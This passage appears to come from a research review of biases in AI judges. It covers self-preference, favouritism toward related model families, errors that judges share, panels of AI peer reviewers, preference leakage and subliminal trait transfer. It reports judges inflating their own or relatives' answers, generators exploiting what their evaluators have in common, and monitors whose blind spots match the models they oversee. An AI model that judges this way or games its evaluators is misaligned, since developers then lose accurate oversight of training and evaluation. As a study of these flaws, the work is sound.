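The two middle columns follow from the win rates and average ranks that Ansari and colleagues report. Claude Opus 5 would look like the most biased judge by win rate alone, because that measure doesn't account for the other judges also ranking its answers first or second. Relative to the other judges' rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own answers about three times as far as Claude Opus 5 did. The Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

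This measure slightly exaggerates the favouritism, because a judge that moves its own answer up a ranking pushes the others down. If all eight judges moved their own answers up equally, an eighth of the gap would come from the other judges pushing an answer down as they raised their own, and each judge would actually be favouring its own answer by about 1.07 places. A more serious limitation is that doctors have not finished checking the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about some merits that the other judges miss, although that would hardly explain why all eight judges favour their own answers.

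AI judges also favor their own answers in image captioning. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models score one another's captions for 4,500 images, then adjusted for how good each model's captions were and how generously each judge scored. When the judges had human-written captions for reference, all 12 overrated their own captions. The adjusted figures show how far a judge's score for itself stands out from the other judges' scores, not how many points the bias adds.

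### Recognition or familiarity

AI judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model was shown two summaries of a news article and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

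Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The fine-tuning taught models to pick their own summary from a pair when asked one question, and they may have done the same when asked a similar one. Roytburg and colleagues' re-run also casts doubt on the preference itself. When another model judged GPT-4's summary the worse of two, GPT-4 was about 20 percentage points less likely to pick it than to pick a similarly inferior summary from another source.

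Preference might also influence self-recognition, with a model claiming whichever text it likes best as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues, using a different set of prompts in 2024, found that models showed no consistent self-recognition and instead chose the answer that seemed best.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of ten possible authors, the models named the right author about 10% of the time, no better than chance. On 500-word texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude models.

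Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers present the texts. Panickssery and colleagues mostly showed models two summaries side by side, and recognition dropped for all three models when they showed only one. Training also matters. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could distinguish its own text from a person's, while the version without assistant training barely could. The chat model used length as one cue, correctly identifying longer texts as its own. Adjusting the model's internal activity could also make it more or less likely to identify a text as its own.

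A judge may not need to recognise anything. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the judge would have given each token in the text. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of one quarter, it is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. As Ansari and colleagues summarise the work, GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. On this account, a judge should be just as generous to equally predictable text from any other author.

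### What happens when the judge is told

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove all differences in writing style. They gave ten models a list of 200 story ingredients, each a single sentence about an event, character, setting or style, and had each model choose 20 for a story, 30 times. The models hadn't written any of the ingredients, but their choices were consistent enough for a simple classifier to identify the chooser 51% of the time.

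The same ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. When the sets were unlabeled, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average ratings. Much of this was deserved. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also gave its sets some of their highest ratings. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but allowed the bias to vary by judge also found no significant average effect, though the judges differed considerably.

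Next, they told the judge that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from another language model, whether or not this was true. The label alone changed the rating by 0.43 points, with sets labelled as the judge's own averaging about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. Six judges both raised their scores when told a set was their own and lowered them when told it was another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered ratings for feasibility.

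Chae and colleagues take the unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This is a weak test, since Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns predictable wording, and the wording here did not vary with authorship. The labelled result is stronger because it shows that belief about authorship can bias a judge even when nothing in the text identifies the author.

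Ansari and colleagues found that labels had the opposite effect. When they showed the judges which model had written each answer to 200 of the medical questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. "Your own selection" identifies the judge's choice directly, but a model name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. In *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as an author on the grounds that it hadn't been released yet. Model names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Claude label raised scores across judges.

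### Why the results differ

Self-preference may depend on how much the task leaves to taste. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used a task that leaves very little to taste. They had models write drafts under rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain name. When a draft broke a rule, they offered a small edit that the program had confirmed as a fix. Either the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, or a different model, in a new one, then accepted or rejected the edit.

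Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. The models that wrote the drafts cited a flaw in the edit for 38 of their 39 rejections. For example, one objected that an edit added the required name but ruined a limerick's rhyme scheme.

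The comparison depends on how strict the outside models were. Models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of fixes to their own answers, while the outside models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. A model's bias toward its own answers could therefore go unnoticed when it is compared with a strict outside model. The models tested were also mid-tier, because the strongest make too few mistakes of this kind to study.

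Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, since Roytburg and colleagues found some of the clearest biases in their study on multiple-choice questions. The studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues' 86% covers only problems where the judge had made a mistake, Yang and colleagues' pairs contain only answers that two outside models scored as equal, and Ansari and colleagues' rankings include every answer, good or bad.

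The same judge can appear to favour or penalise the same answers of its own, depending on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the outside judges did but ranked them 2.2 places higher, apparently because it graded all answers strictly, but its own less so. Results also differ between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in Yang and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured itself in Ansari and colleagues'. The two studies share no models or questions, so it's hard to say whether the model version or the method explains the difference.

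### Corrections and how well they worked

Hiding model names is easy, but every judge in the medical study favoured its own answers with the names hidden. It makes more sense to avoid telling a judge outright which answer is its own, though this can be difficult when a model critiques its own draft in the same conversation, as in the first phase of Constitutional AI.

Another approach is to disguise the style of answers so that judges find it harder to recognise their own. Mahbub and Feng did this by replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing whole answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their stricter control to the same kind of reading-comprehension questions, only one of three judges still favoured its own wrong answers. The other two may have had little self-preference for rewording to remove.

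Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a judge spot wrong answers whichever model wrote them. In the invented example, it might cut judge B's mistakes from 22 to 12 with its own answers and from 20 to 10 with the third model's, leaving the difference at two.

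Detailed criteria haven't helped much either. In the medical study, self-preference was 1.22 places with a five-part rubric and 1.26 without one. Ansari and colleagues also cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which the bias persisted even with a rubric of objective yes-or-no questions.

Yang and colleagues had more success by making the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This makes it harder for one familiar feature to sway the verdict. In four judges with a strong bias, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Self-preference fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average fall in the other three was at most about 19%.

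Using other judges is probably the most dependable correction. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving one model or family for judging only, but warn that the bias may persist because models learn from overlapping text. Averaging over a panel dilutes the bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94 places would shrink to about 0.37 if it were one of eight judges with equal votes. In image captioning, Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted combination of judges reduced the bias without making the scores less accurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes panels as providing real but partial independence, limited by how diverse the judges are. Leaving the generator's own model off the panel removes its vote for itself, but not the votes of closely related models.

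## Preference for related models and errors that models share

Even unrelated models on a panel of judges can learn the same preferences and factual errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. Studies have found that language models strongly prefer AI-written text and have a smaller preference for text from related models. Shared errors may be the hardest of these problems to fix, since pairing models from different families has done little to reduce them.

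### AI text against human text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between a human's description and a model's description of the same item, with each pair shown in both orders. Human judges also chose between some of the same pairs.

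The results were clearest for products. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data and found that the five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the rates were 55% to 76% for the models and 29% for people.

If GPT-4 wrote better descriptions, people should have liked them too. Both descriptions in a pair covered the same product, so the prose gave little reason to think one was the better buy. In *AI-AI Bias*, an early draft, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) allow that the models might be better than people at choosing products, but they think it more likely that AI prose makes a product seem better to the models than it is.

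The draft's claims about paper abstracts are more cautious. The human judges of the abstracts, a group of research assistants, also picked GPT-4's versions 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may just be good at writing abstracts. An abstract is also a sample of the paper's writing, so its style is fairer evidence about the paper than a listing's style is about a product.

Some models tend to choose by position, which probably hides part of their preference for AI text. In the draft, GPT-4 picked whichever product came first about 75% of the time. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content in 80% of comparisons, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. Because each text comes first half the time, the model picks the AI text in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, of all comparisons. It looks almost neutral, even though it strongly prefers AI text when it chooses by content.

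AI reviewers of scientific papers also seem to prefer model-written text. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which they rated model-written papers above human-written ones. Authors can take advantage of this preference. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper arguing against automated peer review, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

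### Shared taste or loyalty to one's own model

In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the same five models wrote the AI descriptions and chose between descriptions, so the data can also show whether each model prefers its own text to other models' text. Simply comparing how often a model picks its own text with how often it picks another model's is misleading, because some models write more attractive text than others. The table shows how often two invented models, A and B, each choose a description written by A or B over one written by a human.

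| | A chooses | B chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions by A | 80% | 74% |
| Descriptions by B | 66% | 64% |

Model A picks its own descriptions 14 points more often than model B's. Most of this gap comes from A writing descriptions that both models pick more often, rather than from A's bias toward its own text, because B also picks A's descriptions more often than its own.

Żatuchin separated these effects with the equation

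share of choices for the AI text = overall level + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ (own text only) + noise.

The writer's effect is how attractive a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser's effect is how much a model favours AI text in general. γ is the preference for its own text that remains after accounting for both effects. When every model both writes and chooses, γ equals the average rate at which models choose their own text minus the average rate at which they choose other models' text. In the example, these rates are 72% and 70%, so γ is 2 percentage points.

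| Items | Own text chosen over human text | Other models' text chosen over human text | γ, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |

Across all three sets, γ was 0.019, or 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin checked this against chance by shuffling which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a γ at least as large.

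The film result is the largest and the least stable. The repository holds several runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries written by GPT-4 and by humans. GPT-4's share of the choices was 54% in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the published one.

The models could still have a small preference for their own text. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a preference (γ) of 3.4 points and a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Even 5 points would be minor beside the 41-to-59-point gap between the models' and people's preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. The models clearly share a preference for AI text, but the study detected no additional preference for their own.

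All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently. Żatuchin also discloses that he runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in whether all models favor the same style of text. This conflict is less worrying than it would be with private data, because readers can recompute the figures from Laurito and colleagues' public data.

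The same method gave a very different result on an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. γ was 14.8 points, and the models also favoured passages by related models. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes in answer to a question restates the answer the model would already give, so a model may rely on its own passage just because the content matches that answer. Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions all drew on the same facts, which left much less for the models to agree or disagree about.

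### Judges and their relatives

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 open-ended prompts. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own answers. An answer earned one point if it won in both orders and half a point if the winner changed with the order.

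| Family | Score from the related judge | Average score from the other three judges | Lift, in points | Related judge's average score for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% |

The last column follows from the design, in which every judge's scores average 50%. Qwen's answers did best overall and Yi's did worst, so comparing that column with the first column of scores would make the Qwen judge look very biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge look fair. The Yi judge rated Yi's answers about level with the rest, while the other three judges rated them clearly lower. Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers gives the lift, which was positive in all four families and averaged 6.7 points.

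As in the medical rankings, part of each lift arises because the other judges favour their own families and so mark the others down. If all four judges favour their relatives equally, this accounts for a quarter of the lift, and each judge's own preference raises its relatives by about 5 points.

Position bias works in the other direction. When the order of the answers was swapped, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, and each of those pairs counted as a draw. Choosing randomly between the answers can't produce a rate above 50%, so some judges must have been following the order. The Gemma judge changed its pick in 78.8% of pairs. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the average lift was 21.1 points, but Awuni and colleagues warn against treating that as the true figure because the stable pairs aren't a representative sample.

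Better answers don't seem to explain the preference for related models. Two human annotators compared some of the same answers, and where they agreed, adjusting for their choice left the preference about as strong. They agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so this check can't rule out smaller differences in quality.

Familiar wording may explain much of the preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge and found that judges typically assigned a token a probability of about 50% in a relative's text and 25% in other text. Adjusting for predictability shrank the statistical link between family and preference by 61%. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation of self-preference but doesn't prove it, because relatives could share another trait that makes their text both more predictable and more likely to be preferred.

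Family preference also appeared in medicine, where Philipp and colleagues had nine judges assess clinical answers from five generators and used physicians' ratings as the reference. Żatuchin reports that judges gave related models a lift of 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. Laurito and colleagues' data contain one related pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which the estimate was slightly negative, at −2.2 points. One pair is too few to say much about family preference, but the contrast is consistent with the preference depending on the task.

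Related models may also share a character, meaning the dispositions and values that a developer has trained into them. Garg (2026) worries in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that the best monitor for a model could be a close relative with the same blind spots. Garg trained judges to have different characters and had them score stories. A judge's character changed its scores for identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

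### Similar models accept each other's mistakes

A judge model can overrate a related model's answers because it favours that model or because the two make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that could involve either. Qwen2.5 72B, judging without an answer key, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

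To study this more broadly, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two models are. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

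Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both will pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model splits 51% to 49% between two options and another splits 49% to 51%, they count as agreeing about half the time, although their top answers differ.

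Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. The adjusted correlations between similarity and acceptance ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and similarity had a greater effect on small judges.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" calls judges' preference for similar models affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce the same result without favouritism. CAPA, the paper's measure of model similarity, rises when two models give the same wrong answer, and a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will accept it from any model. To find out how much of the preference is favouritism, a researcher would have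 to give the judge the same wrong answers from dissimilar models, as Roytburg and colleagues did for self-preference.

Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If a developer replaces an old judge with a better one, the new judge may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but share a larger proportion of them with the generator.

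### How often two judges are wrong together

Suppose a developer uses two judges, and each gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the answers. If their mistakes are correlated, with correlation ρ, the rate is

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With ρ at 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%.

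The correlation also makes the two judges look more reliable to a developer who takes agreement as a sign of quality. Such a developer might send every disagreement to a person and trust the rest. Independent judges would disagree on 32% of answers, and 5.9% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. The correlated judges would disagree on only 12.8%, but 15.6% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong.

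In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to test the common advice to pair judges from different families. They gave 15 open models from five families a large set of true and false claims. They then trained two versions of a probe on each model's internal activity to read off its verdicts.

With one version, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other version, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some cross-family pairs had higher error rates because they included less accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, pairing models from different families lowered the share by about one percentage point with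 the first version and made no difference with the second.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of answers both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the unrelated judge is wrong 25% of the time, that share rises to 9.5%. Improving both judges to a 15% error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it to 6.8%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

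The models gave quick verdicts on fixed claims with their reasoning turned off, and the comparison between families used probes instead of written answers. The arithmetic also applies to judges that reason at length about another model's work, but their errors might be more or less correlated.

Developers can find some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, and developers can tell this without knowing which claim is true. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because these look the same as agreement on the true one. In the models' written verdicts, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes,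 depending on the dataset. The method works worst on judges that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

### Eight AI reviewers on 1,404 papers

Peer review is a harder test of a mixed panel because reviewers have to notice problems that nobody has listed. In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues published a study in which eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. The researchers compared the results with the conferences' human reviews.

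Eight AI reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is respectable for such an inexpensive panel but far from the equivalent of eight separate opinions.

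After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Sharing reviews apparently made the models somewhat less independent without making them more accurate.

Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide whether to accept papers based on other reviewers' reports. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, though most recommended rejection when they read the human reviews instead. Some of this difference is expected, because the conferences had used those human reviews to make their decisions. But the quirks of any single model can't explain why all nine reached the same decision.

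The study measures agreement with people, who can also be wrong, and its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. The two results are compatible because one AI review can be better than one human review even if a second AI review adds less than a second human one. *Position* reports such a pattern in reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, where AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, both on the same paper and across papers.

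### What a mixed panel can repair

A mixed panel is a good remedy for family preference. If each family in a comparison has one judge on the panel and all the judges favour their relatives equally, the preferences cancel. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates picked a different winner from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. They advise developers to keep any one candidate's family from dominating the panel and to report how much the results change with the panel's membership.

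A panel also averages out mistakes that only one judge makes, but the benefit of adding judges runs out quickly if their mistakes are correlated. For n judges whose scores all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard formula gives

number of independent votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.44, nine judges count as two independent votes, and adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar measurement by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading judges provided about two votes' worth of independent information.

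Averaging the judgments of several evaluators does not remove a preference that they all share. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, all five models strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions and people did not, so any average of the five would keep that preference. If most of the evaluators make the same error, a majority vote will repeat it, and the vote may look more convincing than one evaluator's judgment. Training adds a further difficulty because a generator can search for whatever the evaluators have in common, as it did against Rentschler and Roberts's four evaluators.

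Making judges confer before they vote is probably a mistake, given what happened when Wei and colleagues' reviewers read one another's work. Separate verdicts preserve disagreements, which a developer can use to choose answers for a human to check. The human also needs to check some answers on which all the judges agree, since disagreement can't reveal a mistake they share.

Those checked answers can be used to choose judges by how often each is wrong and how often they are wrong on the same answers. It is usually better to start with accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector specifically to find false claims that two models had both accepted, and it reached an AUC of 0.82. A more accurate set of probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached 0.90 on the same task.

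## What a judge's bias does to the model it trains

Most measurements of self-preference and family preference come from judges that compare answers by different models. In RLAIF, however, the answers in a comparison usually come from a single generator, so a judge's bias affects training if it depends on how each answer is written, but not if it gives all of that generator's answers the same bonus.

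### When a bonus cancels

Suppose a generator writes four answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An unbiased judge gives exactly these scores, so the advantages in the group-relative update (each score minus the group mean) are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. If a judge related to the generator adds 0.3 to every score because of that relationship, the mean also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same.

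The effect is different if the bonus depends on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own style. In the table, the judge's score for each answer is its quality plus half its likeness score.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage from a fair judge | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Likeness to the judge's style | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
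| Score with the bonus | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Advantage with the bonus | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.04 | +0.19 |

A, the worst answer, now ranks above the second worst. A fair judge would have discouraged A more than any other answer, but this one barely discourages it. If this happens on many prompts, the generator drifts towards the judge's style and the quality of its answers falls.

In general, the distortion to an answer's advantage is its own bonus minus the group's average bonus. A judge that strongly favors its own answers could therefore be harmless in training if it gives every answer in the group the same bonus. Bonuses that vary within the group could do a lot of damage, even if they average zero. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places too high, but to predict how it would distort training, a developer would need to know how much its errors vary among one generator's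 answers to the same prompt.

At least part of family preference probably varies among answers from the same generator. Awuni and colleagues found that a text's predictability to the judge accounted for much of the preference, whereas a broad measure of similarity in style and meaning didn't predict the verdicts. Some of a generator's answers will be more predictable to the judge than others. But the study compared answers from different families, so it doesn't show how much the preference varies among one generator's answers.

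The cancellation fails when a group mixes answers from several models. In Liu and colleagues' South African president example, one answer came from Flan-T5-XXL and the other from GPT-4, so a judge that gives GPT models a fixed bonus would raise only the GPT-4 answer's score. In the group of four above, if only answer B came from a model related to the judge, a bonus of 0.3 would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.7, ahead of C. Developers who train on existing collections of answers from many models can run into this problem.

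It also fails when scores have a threshold or a ceiling. Suppose the judge passes every answer that scores at least 0.5. A fair judge passes C and D. If the judge adds 0.3 to every score, all four pass and the generator learns nothing from the group.

### Preference leakage

Even if a fixed bonus cancels during training, it affects the results when the same judge compares the finished model with its rivals. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a related problem, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers or those of related models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, and had the three original models compare the resulting students.

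For each student in a pair, they calculated

excess = (win rate from its related judge − average win rate from both judges)/average win rate from both judges.

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time and Gemini picks that same student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and the excess is 20% because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

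The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6%, which would mean each judge picked its own student about 62% of the time if the students were equally good. The students of GPT-4o and Llama had scores close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. The score only compares two judges with each other, so it would miss any preference they share, and GPT-4o and Llama may share one.

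Li and colleagues distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers: they can be the same model, be linked by inheritance, or belong to the same family. The table shows results for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as judges throughout. In the inheritance rows, the training answers came from a Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers.

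| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts in both generations | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts in the second generation | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The inheritance result is striking because the judge's preference passed through two generations of students with little loss.

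All of these students learned by imitating whole answers. In the case closest to RLAIF, the related model only picks the better of two answers, and the student learns from those labels through DPO. The score there was lower, at 5.2%, equivalent to a judge picking its own student about 53% of the time. The drop makes sense because a label can only favour a style that one of the two answers already has, while an imitated answer passes on everything about how the judge writes. Its size is uncertain, though, because the DPO result comes from one pair of judges and one student model.

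An experiment in Norwegian supports the same conclusion. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) used Mistral Nemo 12B, which writes poor Norwegian, to judge a generator's answers. The trained generator was much more fluent than its judge. The paper suggests this is because the generator learned only from its own answers, which were already fluent.

The judges in Li and colleagues' study didn't seem to recognise their own students' answers. Given a pair of answers, GPT-4o picked its own student's 52% of the time, and the other two judges did worse than chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry distinctive features. In a later test, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style.

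A developer who trains a model on a judge's answers and then uses the same judge to measure the model's progress will tend to overstate it. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of human-labelled comparisons helped most, reducing a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any list that contains anything else and fine-tune a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on the rest. When they ask the student for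 its favourite animal, it says cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect with more animals than Cloud and colleagues did, but found it fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights.

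The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one set-up, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training. With no system prompt, the figure was 13%, not far above the 9% baseline. It's hard to say whether LoRA also explains Cloud and colleagues' clearest results, because those came from OpenAI's models and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

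### Whether a judge's scores can carry a trait

A judge in RLAIF could pass on a hidden trait only through its scores or choices, because the generator doesn't imitate the judge's text. Two studies from 2026 found that this can happen under narrow conditions.

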